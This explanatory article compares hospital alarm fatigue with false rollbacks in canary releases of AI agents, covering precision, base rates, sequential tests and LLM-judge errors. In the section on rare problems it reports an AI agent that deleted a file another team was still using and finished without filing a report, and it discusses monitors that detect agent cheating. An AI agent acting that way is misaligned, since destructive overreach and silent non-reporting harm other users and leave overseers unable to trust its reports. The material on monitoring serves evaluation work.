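# Alarm fatigue and the cost of false rollbacks: lessons for AI agents from hospitals and site reliability engineering

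## What are alarm fatigue and false rollbacks?

Alarm fatigue is a weaker or slower response to alarms among people who have already met many that needed no action. Ruskin and Bliss (2019), in *Alarm Fatigue and Patient Safety*, define it as a measurable increase in the time clinicians take to respond, or a decrease in the share of alarms they respond to. Nurses and doctors experience it with patient monitors, which sound when a heart rate or oxygen reading crosses a limit. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, experience it during nights on call. A rollback returns a live system to an earlier version, and a false rollback removes a version that was no worse than the one it restores. Both problems begin with signals that prompt a response when none is needed. Companies that run AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as issuing refunds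 or changing records) are at risk of both because they revise their agents often and want to remove bad revisions quickly.

An invented retailer will serve as the example. Its customer-service agent handles 20,000 conversations a day, answering questions, changing delivery addresses and paying refunds. About twice a week, its engineers finish a new version, usually by rewriting the prompt, the standing instructions given to the underlying model. On its first day, the new version handles 5% of conversations, or about 1,000, and the old version handles the rest. A separate program grades every conversation as a success or a failure. The old version fails in about 5% of conversations. If the new version's measured failure rate at the end of the day is more than two percentage points above the old one's, the system withdraws the new version without human approval.

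Engineers call the first-day arrangement a canary release, after the birds that miners took underground as an early warning of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines it as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change and an evaluation of it. The part of the service that receives the change is the canary, and the rest is the control. This limits the damage a faulty change can do. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails 20% of the requests it receives, but it receives only 5% of traffic, so only 1% of the service's requests fail because of it. Canary releases are useful even when changes have already been tested. According to Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, Google's reliability engineers saw so many outages follow releases that they now assume any new release may contain a bug.

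The same practice is now used for AI agents. Google Cloud's *Traffic splitting (A/B testing)* explains how to divide customer conversations between two versions of an agent, using a 90/10 split as an example. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new version at 5–10% of traffic.

The two-point rule in the example is a trigger, a rule that starts a rollback or another protective action when a measurement crosses a limit. The size of the limit matters. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises teams to watch a changed prompt on a small share of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and to roll back immediately if pass rates drop or user satisfaction declines. Taken literally, that rule would cause many false rollbacks, because a version exactly as good as its predecessor will measure slightly lower about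 half the time. The retailer's two-point margin allows for this random variation. With 1,000 conversations in the canary, chance alone would cause a rollback of an equally good version only a few times in a thousand releases, so most of the retailer's false alarms will have other causes.

### The four outcomes

A new version may or may not be worse than the old one, and the trigger may or may not fire, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the retailer tries 100 versions in a year and 10 are worse. The trigger fires on 8 of those 10 and on 9 of the 90 healthy ones.

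| | Trigger fires | Trigger stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| New version is worse | Correct alarm: 8 | Missed failure: 2 |
| New version is no worse | False alarm: 9 | Correct silence: 81 |

Recall, or sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real problems that raise an alarm, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of healthy cases that the trigger wrongly flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The base rate is the share of all checked cases that have the problem, which for this retailer is 10 in 100. Precision, or positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of alarms raised by a real problem. The trigger fired 17 times, 8 of them for real problems, so its precision is about 47%.

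More than half of the alarms are wrong, even with a 10% false alarm rate, because the rate is the share of healthy versions that set off an alarm, and there are nine times as many healthy versions as bad ones. An engineer who hears the rate may suppose that nine alarms in ten are right. The engineer on duty notices precision, the share of alarms that are right, because nobody gets a message about the 81 healthy versions that correctly raised no alarm.

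The number of false alarms also depends on whether the rate applies to releases or conversations. With one decision per release and a 10% false alarm rate, the retailer gets nine false alarms a year. If it also put an alarm on each conversation, with the same 10% rate, it would get about 1,900 false alarms a day from the roughly 19,000 conversations that go well.

Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Google says that too strict a definition of acceptable behaviour for canaries produces many false positives, while too loose a definition lets bad releases through. Ruskin and Bliss explain that makers of medical equipment deliberately set default limits so that the device misses nothing. As a result, most alarms have low precision and staff often ignore them.

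### False alarms and true alarms that need no answer

Suppose the new version ends its conversations with a different phrase, and the grading program counts those conversations as failures because it looks for the old phrase. The alarm is false, since the new version isn't failing more often, and the engineers should fix the grading program.

Now suppose the new version gives customers the wrong opening hours for a public holiday, and failures rise as a result. The alarm is true, but by the time an engineer opens it the next morning, the holiday is over and there is nothing to do. An alarm that needs no response is called nonactionable, whether it is false or the event is real but doesn't matter.

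In operating rooms, electrocautery, the use of electric current to cut or seal tissue, can disturb a heart tracing and set off a false alarm for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, in a patient whose heart is beating normally. A ventilator's apnea alarm, which signals that the patient has stopped breathing, may sound while a doctor is putting in the breathing tube. This alarm is true, but the doctor already knows that the patient isn't breathing through the machine. Ruskin and Bliss class both alarms as nonactionable, the first as an equipment artifact and the second as a true but clinically insignificant event.

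False alarms and true alarms about trivial events need different remedies. Better sensors and better grading programs fix false alarms, but trivial alarms go away only when someone changes what the rule monitors or where its limit is set. Research has focused more on false alarms, the easier problem. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine* (Chromik, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 69 publications on computer systems meant to relieve alarm fatigue. Most of those that tried to reduce the number of alarms addressed only technical correctness, not clinical relevance.

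During a canary release, real errors can trigger an alarm even when the new version did not cause them. Google gives an example in which an unrelated event causes some errors before a canary planned to last thirty minutes begins. The monitoring system judges the canary by errors per hour, which still includes the earlier errors, so it marks the new version as bad. A rollback decision depends only on whether the new version is worse than the old one, so this kind of alarm counts as false even though the errors were real.

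### From noise to missed failures

The worry about noisy alarms is that many false or nonactionable alarms lower people's trust in the alarm system, which leads them to mute or override alarms. They then miss real failures because they have silenced the alarm or don't believe it.

Muting an alarm stops its notifications but leaves the check running. *Configure silences*, a page in the manual for the monitoring tool Grafana, describes a silence that suppresses notifications for a set period while the software keeps evaluating the rule. The alarm still appears on screen for anyone who looks. Switching off the rule is more drastic because it leaves no record that the limit was crossed.

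An override is a human decision to proceed despite an alarm or a stop decision. At the retailer, an engineer sees that the trigger has withdrawn Thursday's version, concludes that the grader is malfunctioning again, and releases the version to everybody. This can be reasonable, since an engineer who overrode all 17 of the year's alarms would be right nine times. But the other eight overrides would release a worse agent to every customer.

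*Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 publications and proposes a common medical definition. It describes much the same sequence in hospitals. Frequent false alarms gradually erode staff's trust, until they disregard an alarm that signals a genuine medical problem. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

Each link needs its own evidence, and the evidence is uneven. On the link from noise to distrust and muting, *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* found that nurses in government hospitals in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, often disabled alarms and lost confidence in them when their units had frequent false alarms. The study was cross-sectional, so it cannot establish whether the false alarms came before the nurses' reactions. For software, Google warns that a canary process built on noisy measurements may end up "disabled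 or ignored by operators". This warning is based on practitioners' experience with a great many releases, not on a measurement.

Reports of serious harm to patients give some evidence for the last link, from muting alarms to harm. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, collects these reports. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, puts the total for alarms at 98 events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death. The Joint Commission's *Sentinel Event Alert, Issue 50* lists alarm signals that someone had inappropriately turned off as a contributing factor in 36 of the reports, compared with 30 for missing or inadequate alarm systems and 25 for alarms that staff could not hear in every area. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, and one event can have several contributing factors, so the figures are a poor guide to how often this happens, but they do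 show that it happens and that patients die. They don't show why staff turned the alarms off, which matters most here.

People may also stop answering alarms mainly because they have too much to do, rather than because they distrust them. Michels and colleagues note that too many true alarms can also cause alarm fatigue, and Ruskin and Bliss report that the cry-wolf effect is more likely when workload is high. If distrust is the cause, the retailer should raise the precision of its trigger, even if the number of alarms stays the same. If workload is the cause, it should cut the number of alarms, including true ones.

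### When a rollback is false

A rollback is justified if the version it removes was worse than the version it restores, and false if it wasn't, however well the engineers carried it out. The retailer might be right to withdraw a version that pays some refunds twice but do it badly, for example by restoring Tuesday's version, which had a fault of its own that nobody had noticed. AWS advises teams to name a known-good version as the target, because the previous version "might have been shipped an hour ago and never proven stable". It also warns that a rollback procedure written six months ago and never run may not work. A team that counts such episodes as false rollbacks will make rollbacks harder to trigger when it should be rehearsing its procedure.

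Even a justified rollback that goes smoothly restores only the agent's configuration. It cannot reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world, such as paying the double refunds. In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) makes the same point about agents that revise themselves.

A false rollback happens when a false alarm causes a healthy release to be undone. According to *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018), the release process may go forward, go back or alert a human when a canary ends. If it alerts a human, a false alarm takes some of that person's time and patience while the healthy version goes on serving customers. If it goes back automatically, no one has a chance to notice that the alarm was false before the rollback. AWS's *Roll back your CloudFormation stack on alarm breach with rollback triggers*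 describes automatic rollback for cloud infrastructure, in which engineers choose the alarms to watch during an update and the system undoes the update if any one of them goes off. Under this rule, five independent alarms that each misfire on 2% of healthy updates would together undo nearly 10% of them.

In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) assign separate costs to alerts and rollbacks for prediction models whose accuracy decays as the world changes. An alert notifies someone and leaves the current model in service, whereas a rollback discards the new model, restores the old one and starts a holding period in which retraining is mostly barred. By default, they set the cost of an alert at 5% of the cost of retraining a model and the cost of a rollback at 20%. These figures are assumptions, and the rollback figure covers only the work of the rollback itself.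 They count any accuracy lost by going back to an older model separately, as wrong predictions.

False rollbacks are also hard to count. A bad version that the trigger misses goes on to serve all 20,000 conversations a day, so complaints will probably expose it. But once the trigger withdraws a healthy version, that version stops serving users and produces no more evidence that the rollback was a mistake. Unless the engineers retest the withdrawn versions, the year's records will show 17 bad versions caught, even though nine of them were healthy. Published counts have the same weakness. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports a global survey in which 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing agent after deployment. Some of those companies may have switched the agent off altogether rather than gone back to an earlier version,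 and the figure doesn't show how many of the agents were worse than what replaced them.

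## Why can a good detector still raise mostly false alarms?

More than half of the retailer's alarms were false because only one version in ten was bad. A short formula gives the precision of any detector. Let r stand for recall, f for the false alarm rate and p for the base rate. Among N cases, pN have the problem and the detector flags a share r of them, which gives rpN correct alarms. The other (1 − p)N cases are healthy and the detector flags a share f of them, which gives f(1 − p)N false alarms. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives precision, and N cancels:

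precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For the retailer, recall is 80% and the other two rates are both 10%, so this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%, as before.

### Rare problems

Suppose a better detector, with recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, is used to look for cheating by AI agents. The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. It gives cheating rates for 20 models, where each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one such run, in which an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

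Faisal gives the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Gray Swan gives the other three rates in the table. The alarm counts are calculated for a hypothetical 10,000 runs of each model.

| Model | Cheating rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 72 | 496 | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 720 | 460 | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 1,674 | 407 | 80% |
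| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 5,652 | 186 | 97% |

The detector is equally good in every row. A team that replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash with GPT-6.2 Astra would get about a tenth as many alarms, but nearly nine in ten of them would be false. An engineer who judged the detector by its alarms would conclude that it had broken.

The ratio of correct alarms to false ones is (r/f) × p/(1 − p). For this detector r/f is 18, so precision reaches 50% only when at least one case in 19 (about 5%) has the problem. When problems are rare, reducing this detector's false alarm rate would improve precision more than raising its recall. At a base rate of 0.8%, catching every cheating run would still leave precision at only 14%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%, with recall left at 90%, would raise precision to 42%.

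These base rates come from test scenarios. According to Faisal, the 25 scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. A company's agents do a different mix of work and may cheat more or less often. If an agent cheated in 0.08% of its live runs, a tenth of the lowest rate in the table, the same detector's precision would be about 1.4%. A team therefore needs to estimate its own base rate before it can tell how likely an alarm is to be correct.

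Software releases have the same problem. Asker and Levy, in *Detecting faulty deployments*, describe how Datadog, which sells monitoring software, built a detector for bad releases. They expected from the start that precision could be low even with a low false alarm rate, because few releases are faulty. They also found that a random sample labelled by hand would contain almost no bad releases to learn from.

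### Few conversations and many checks

The false alarm rate is an input to the formula. For a trigger that monitors a live agent, that rate depends on how much data the trigger has, how many measurements it checks and how often it checks them.

Suppose the retailer runs a second, smaller agent for business customers, which handles 200 conversations a day and fails in 4% of them. It averages 8 failures a day, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 2.8, so a day with 3 failures (1.5%) or 13 (6.5%) is not unusual. An alarm that goes off whenever the day's rate exceeds 6% will go off on about 6% of healthy days, or about 22 times a year. If the true failure rate rose to 6%, the same alarm would go off on only about two days in five. On-call alerts for services with little traffic have the same problem.

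Only more data fully solves the problem, and collecting it is slow because halving the random variation takes four times as many conversations. A suitable test at least keeps engineers from reading too much into small numbers. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that CloudKitchens, which processes food orders, added Fisher's exact test to its canary system because it worked much better on small data sets than the original test. Fisher's test takes the total number of failures as given and calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly. Suppose the old version fails 8 times in 200 conversations and the new one 13 times in 200. Chance alone would put 13 or more of the 21 failures in the new version's group nearly one time in five, so the engineers have little reason to roll back.

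A trigger that uses many measurements has more chances to be wrong, as with the five cloud alarms described earlier. With 20 independent checks, each with a 1% false alarm rate, a healthy version has a 0.99²⁰ chance of passing them all, or about 82%, so about 18% of healthy versions fail at least one. Real checks overlap (a slow database raises both delays and errors), so the true figure is lower, but still well above 1%. The calculation applies wherever a single failed check fails the release, as at Google. CloudKitchens began with the same rule, and Dauginis and Chen say that unreliable measurements then led to many unnecessary rollbacks, which frustrated the company's engineers.

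One remedy is to make each check stricter. If each of the 20 checks misfires on only 0.05% of healthy versions, together they will misfire on about 1%, but each check will also catch fewer real faults. Datadog's first detector instead called a release faulty only if every check flagged it. Two independent checks that each misfire 5% of the time will both misfire only 0.25% of the time. But if each has a recall of 90%, they will both flag only 81% of the real faults. Asker and Levy handled this loss by starting with a few checks that caught nearly every fault, studying the false alarms, and adding a check or adjusting a limit each time.

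CloudKitchens divided its checks into three groups. A failed critical check rolls the release back immediately. A failed warning check pages an engineer, who decides whether the problem is real. Checks in the third group only write to a log, and engineers promote a check to the next group when it has a good record. This seems the most useful of the three remedies for a team with a new agent, because the team can measure a check's false alarm rate before letting it trigger rollbacks.

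### Repeated looks

The retailer's trigger makes one decision, at the end of the first day. Running it every hour could stop a bad version by mid-morning, but it would also raise more false alarms, because an ordinary statistical test keeps its stated false alarm rate only if it is applied once. A test with a 5% rate, checked ten times at even intervals as the data builds up, will flag a healthy version at least once about 19% of the time. Ten separate experiments would give 40%, but the rate is lower here because each check includes the data from earlier checks. The rate keeps rising with more checks, and a false alarm is certain if they continue indefinitely.

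Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe how this happened at Netflix. Its canary system used tests designed for a single look, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems early. The paper presents a replacement test that stays valid however often developers check the results. Its main example is the delay between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. The test compares the full distribution of delays under the old and new versions, because a new version could leave the average unchanged and still make a few viewers wait much longer.

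1. For each version, the system keeps a running curve of the share of delays so far that fall at or below each length of time.
2. It draws a band around each curve to allow for chance. For a single look, a band that reaches √(ln(2/α) / 2n) above and below the curve is wide enough, where n is the number of observations and α is the accepted chance of error. Netflix uses a wider band, which reaches 0.85 × √((ln ln(en) + 0.8 ln(1612/α)) / n). The chance that this band *ever* fails to contain the true curve, at any point in an endless test, is at most α.
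3. As data arrives, the system checks whether the two bands have separated anywhere in the direction of longer delays. If they have, it stops the test and reports a regression, meaning that the new version is worse.
4. If the bands haven't separated, the test ends once they are narrow enough to rule out any difference larger than a tolerance that the developer chose beforehand.

Two equally good versions have the same true curve. While both bands contain that curve, they must overlap, and the test can't report a regression. The system divides α between the two bands, so the chance that either band ever fails to contain the curve is at most α. The chance of a false alarm is therefore also at most α, no matter how many times the system looks at the data. This guarantee requires a wider band. With 1,000 observations and α at 5%, a single-look band reaches 4.3 percentage points either side of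 the curve, and the always-valid band reaches 8.7. Without the fourth step, the test of a healthy version would usually never end.

Lindon and colleagues ran 100 simulated tests in which the two versions were identical, checking after every new pair of observations up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 runs. The sequential test raised none. Its rate was below the permitted 5% because the guarantee covers a test that runs forever, and these runs were finite.

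They also report two real releases. In one, the new version increased the start-up delay, and the test detected this after about 65 seconds. In the other, a bug prevented videos from playing on several kinds of device. The test found the bug in about 11 seconds using the time between successful starts, which grows when fewer videos start. Both results used a stricter 1% error limit. The older approach would have taken 30 minutes or more. These cases show that guarding against false alarms from repeated looks needn't slow down the detection of a large fault, though two chosen cases can't show how often the test finds a fault.

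But the retailer has far fewer customers than Netflix has viewers. By the formula in step 2, with α at 5%, a measured difference of two percentage points would separate the bands only after about 31,000 canary conversations, which would take a month at 1,000 a day. The bands have to be this wide because they work for any kind of measurement. The retailer should instead use a sequential test designed for success-or-failure outcomes, which would need far fewer conversations.

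Later work has adapted the idea to other settings. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortens canary tests by first adjusting for known differences between users. *Anytime-Valid A/B Testing of Counting Processes* covers the arrival of crashes and customer support calls, which is close to what a company with a customer-service agent would monitor. Schultzberg and Ankargren, drawing on their work at Spotify, explain in *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* that the best test depends partly on how the data arrives. If the retailer's grades come in batches, the retailer can plan ten looks in advance and set the false alarm rate for each to about 1%, which keeps the overall rate near 5%.

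No test can make up for missing data. With its detectors tuned to similar precision at each point, Datadog found 25% of faulty releases after 10 minutes, 37% after 20 minutes and 63% after an hour. Subtle faults take longer to show up than obvious ones, so a trigger that must decide within 10 minutes and rarely raise a false alarm will miss most faulty releases.

### Errors by AI judges

So far we have assumed that we know which conversations failed. But the retailer relies on a program to grade each conversation, and for agents that program is often another AI model, which researchers call a judge. A judge has its own recall and false alarm rate. Suppose that 2% of an agent's conversations really fail, and that the judge has a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Of 1,000 conversations, it correctly flags 18 of the 20 failures and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 successes. The measured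 failure rate is therefore 6.7%, more than three times the true one. Grading more conversations won't reduce this error.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work backwards. The reported rate q is rp + f(1 − p), which is the same as f + (r − f)p. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

and here (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 returns the true 2%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges in the same way. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that uncorrected judges make good systems look worse than they are and bad systems look better. For the judge in the example, the changeover comes at a failure rate of one in three. Almost any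 agent fit to serve customers is on the side where the judge overstates its failures.

The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of r and f, and published measurements of judges on agent transcripts differ widely. The test closest to the retailer's case, *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), used 400 runs from a simulated support desk. Of these, 100 were correct, and each of the other 300 was a correct run with a single fault inserted, such as paying a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. When a small open model was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it caught 61% of the faults and wrongly flagged 33% of the correct runs. If 5% of conversations were faulty, its precision would be 9%. When the same model was given every step and instructed to check each one, it caught 86% of the faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs.

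Even the 61% figure overstates how well the first arrangement works. An improper refund of the right amount produces the same reply as a proper one, so a judge that reads only the reply can't tell them apart. It flagged runs with this kind of fault as often as the correct runs they came from, so part of its recall came from flagging refunds whether or not they were proper. The result for the second arrangement is also less certain than it looks, because 100 correct runs are too few to rule out a false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, precision would be 55% instead of 100%. When Mohammadi let a model run the support desk and make its own mistakes, the step-by-step judge flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the 47 others. The automatic labels for those runs miss two kinds of fault, so some of those four may have been faulty.

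*AgentRewardBench* (2025) had experts label the runs of web agents. When a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reported an unintended side effect in these runs, it was right only about 7% of the time. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested several newer judges on 292 of the same benchmark's runs. When the AI judges that write out a verdict called a run successful, they were right 77–89% of the time, but they graded 35–65% of the successful runs as failures. That caution suits developers who want clean examples to train on, but it is a serious defect for a team counting failures. Every judge tested also struggled to detect side effects, which occurred in only 19 of the 292 runs.

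*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods of judging phone agents with human labels on 931 runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, depending on the method and the model behind it. Pairs of human labellers agreed 88% of the time before they settled their differences, so the best judges agreed with the final labels about as often as people agreed with each other. One model was too strict and another too lenient, so a team that changes its judge model may see the reported failure rate jump even though the agent is the same.

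Judges do worst when an agent wrongly says it has finished the job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five judges with five styles of prompt on 9,876 customer-service and similar runs. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as proof of success. Simple detectors based on word frequencies scored 0.83 on the same runs and found four to eight times as many false claims as the best judge for the same number of alarms. Where an agent's work leaves a record, such as a refund in the payments system, checking the record directly would avoid the problem.

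Because judges vary this much, a team has to measure r and f on its own agent by having people grade a sample of conversations that the judge has also graded. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, did part of this for a monitor that looks for cheating in agent transcripts. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then used cheating cases that people had found to estimate how many the monitor missed. For an agent that rarely fails, it is most important to measure the false alarm rate accurately. If the judge in the example had a false alarm rate of 4% and the team believed it was 5%, the corrected failure rate would be off by more than a percentage point, when the true failure rate is about 3%. To estimate the false alarm rate to within one point, people would have to grade about 1,800 successful conversations. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes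 this uncertainty, and a procedure for using a small graded pilot sample to choose how many more successes and failures to grade.

Comparing two versions helps when the judge makes the same errors on both, because the extra 5% of false failures then appears on each side and nearly cancels. But a new version often changes how the agent writes, which can change the judge's errors. If the false alarm rate rose from 5% to just over 7% on the new version's conversations, the measured failure rate would rise by two points and the retailer's trigger would withdraw a healthy version.

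*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large this effect can be, using two models' answers to biology exam questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Applying a single Rogan–Gladen correction to both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was far worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for the first model, and the shared correction magnified that difference. A method that used separate human labels for each model correctly put the first model ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

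Collecting fresh labels for every version would be too much work for the retailer, which has two releases a week and 1,000 canary conversations in each. People would have to grade so many conversations to trust the correction that they could simply count the failures themselves. It would take less work to have someone read only the conversations that the judge flagged, 67 in the example and a similar number from the old version, before the trigger acts. This removes the false failures from both counts. The failures that the judge missed remain, but they distort the comparison only if the judge misses more of them in one version than in the other.

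## What have hospitals learned from noisy patient monitors?

Nurses and researchers have gone through thousands of patient monitor alarms one at a time and decided whether each was right, which is what the retailer would have to do for its judge. Hospitals have also spent more than a decade trying to make their monitors quieter, and many have cut the number of alarms. There is much less evidence that staff then respond faster, and hardly any that patients do better.

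### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor turns a signal from the patient's body into an alarm in four steps.

1. Sensors take the measurements. Sticky electrodes on the chest pick up the heart's electrical activity, a clip on the finger estimates the oxygen in the blood, and some patients have a line in an artery that measures blood pressure.
2. The monitor compares each measurement with a lower and an upper limit. For heart rhythms it looks for a pattern instead, such as six or more fast beats in a row that start in the lower chambers of the heart.
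3. It waits, usually for a few seconds, to see whether the measurement returns to the normal range.
4. It gives the alarm a priority, which determines the sound. On one common model, a crisis makes three beeps that keep repeating, a warning makes two beeps, an advisory makes one, and a message only puts text on the screen. Some crisis alarms go on sounding until someone silences them, even if the cause has gone.

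Noise can enter at any of these steps. An electrode that dries out or comes loose gives a broken signal. When patients brush their teeth, they shake the electrodes in a rhythm that looks like a dangerous heartbeat. ECRI's *Joint Commission Releases Sentinel Event Alert on Alarm Hazards* (2013) also lists alarm limits that are too tight and default settings that nobody has adjusted for the patient.

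Default alarm limits cause trouble because a hospital applies the same ones to every patient on a unit. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, whose heart rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's upper limit was 130. Nobody changed it, and over six days the monitor raised 15,433 alarms for a high heart rate and 15,296 for the atrial fibrillation itself, or about 211 alarms an hour in total. The manufacturer's default limit was 150, so the hospital caused many of these alarms by tightening the limit.

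### A month of alarms in five intensive care units

That patient was one of 461 whom Drew and colleagues studied at the University of California, San Francisco. They recorded every signal, setting and alarm from all the patients in five adult intensive care units, with 77 beds in total, during March 2013. The monitors raised 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

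Four nurse researchers then judged 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart rhythm that the hospital thought important enough to announce with a sound. Under their written protocol, an alarm for a stopped heart, for example, was false if the patient's arterial pressure had not dropped or if any of the seven available leads (views of the heart's electrical activity) showed a beat. When pairs of researchers separately rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95% of them. Overall, 88.8% of the alarms were false, so precision was about 11%.

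| Alarm | What it reports | Alarms | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | Chaotic rhythm that pumps no blood | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | No heartbeat for 5–6 seconds | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | Six or more fast beats from the lower chambers | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | No heartbeat for 3 seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | Six or more beats from the lower chambers at 50–100 a minute | 4,361 | 95% |
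| Ventricular bradycardia | Three or more slow beats from the lower chambers | 1,260 | 97% |

A single patient produced 5,725 of these alarms, or 45%, but this doesn't distort the overall figure much. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

Many of the errors occurred because the monitor failed to use a lead with a clear signal. In the same patient, the heart's signal was weak in the leads from the arms and legs but clear in the lead from the chest. At least one lead plainly showed a heartbeat in 91% of the false asystole alarms and 94% of the false pause alarms. Drew and colleagues rated the signal as poor in only 9% of the false alarms, fewer than they had expected, although short bursts of movement in an otherwise good signal caused many others. Some errors came from setup, since staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker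 mode for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

Many of the true alarms needed no response either. Under treatment guidelines, accelerated ventricular rhythm needs no treatment in hospital, and none of the 4,361 alarms for it accompanied a cardiac arrest. The manufacturer had set this alarm to show silent text, but the hospital had raised it to a two-beep warning. After the study, the hospital restored the silent setting, expecting to remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

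The most frequent alarm, with 854,901 in the month, was for single extra heartbeats and similar short irregularities. In the 1960s doctors believed that these led to fatal rhythms, and nurses had standing orders to treat them with drugs. In 1989 a large trial found more deaths among patients who took such drugs than among those on placebo, so doctors stopped treating the extra beats. Monitors were still reporting them 24 years later, though this hospital had silenced those alarms. A company that changes its AI agents twice a week could accumulate outdated alarms much faster.

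### Are 72% to 99% of alarms false?

Articles about alarm fatigue often repeat that 72% to 99% of hospital alarms are false, as Sendelbach and Funk wrote in a 2013 nursing article that summed up earlier studies. Other sources use similar numbers but define the alarms differently. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, give 72% to 99% as the share of alarms that are nonactionable or clinically irrelevant. The Joint Commission's range is 85% to 99%, which Becker's ASC's *joint commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety* describes as the share of signals needing no clinical intervention. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* uses the same range for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant", while *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* gives 86%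 to 99.5% and calls them all false.

The percentage depends heavily on whether you count only false alarms or all nonactionable ones. In one of the older counts, Lawless had the staff of a children's intensive care unit record every alarm for seven days. According to *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, 1,481 of the 2,176 alarms (68%) were false. Staff had set off another 576 (26%) while handling the patient or the equipment, and only 119 (5%) led to a change in treatment. Counting both the false alarms and the ones staff set off, nearly 95% were nonactionable.

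The two ends of the famous range come from studies that counted different alarms on different kinds of unit, so the range isn't an average or a margin of error. It also mixes false alarms with true ones that didn't matter, so it supports the claim that most monitor alarms need no response, but not the claim that most monitor readings are wrong. The 88.8% from San Francisco is easier to interpret because it counts only false alarms, but it covers six rhythm alarms and leaves out the oxygen, breathing and blood pressure alarms that also sound all day.

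Counts of alarms vary even more than estimates of how many are false. An earlier American database that Drew and colleagues used for comparison had 48 alarms per bed per day, while Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore averaged 350 and one of its units had 771. The database's count was probably low because it included only patients with a line in an artery, who are usually sedated and move little. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in the emergency departments of three Swedish hospitals. On average, an alarm went off every 30 seconds at the two larger hospitals and every two minutes at the rural one.

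A raw total can also hide an improvement. *Improving alarm management to reduce alarm fatigue in critical care* (2025), summarised in Biomedical Observer's *When Every Beep Is a "Boy Who Cried Wolf"*, recorded 119,158 alarms in one intensive care unit before the hospital trained staff and adjusted the monitors, and 151,840 afterwards, a rise of 27%. But the most urgent technical alarms, which report equipment faults, fell by 61%. The total also depends on how many patients the unit had and how ill they were, so we can't tell from either number whether the unit became a better place to work. The researchers also found that the monitors had no separate settings for dying patients receiving comfort care, whose vital signs are likely to set off alarms.

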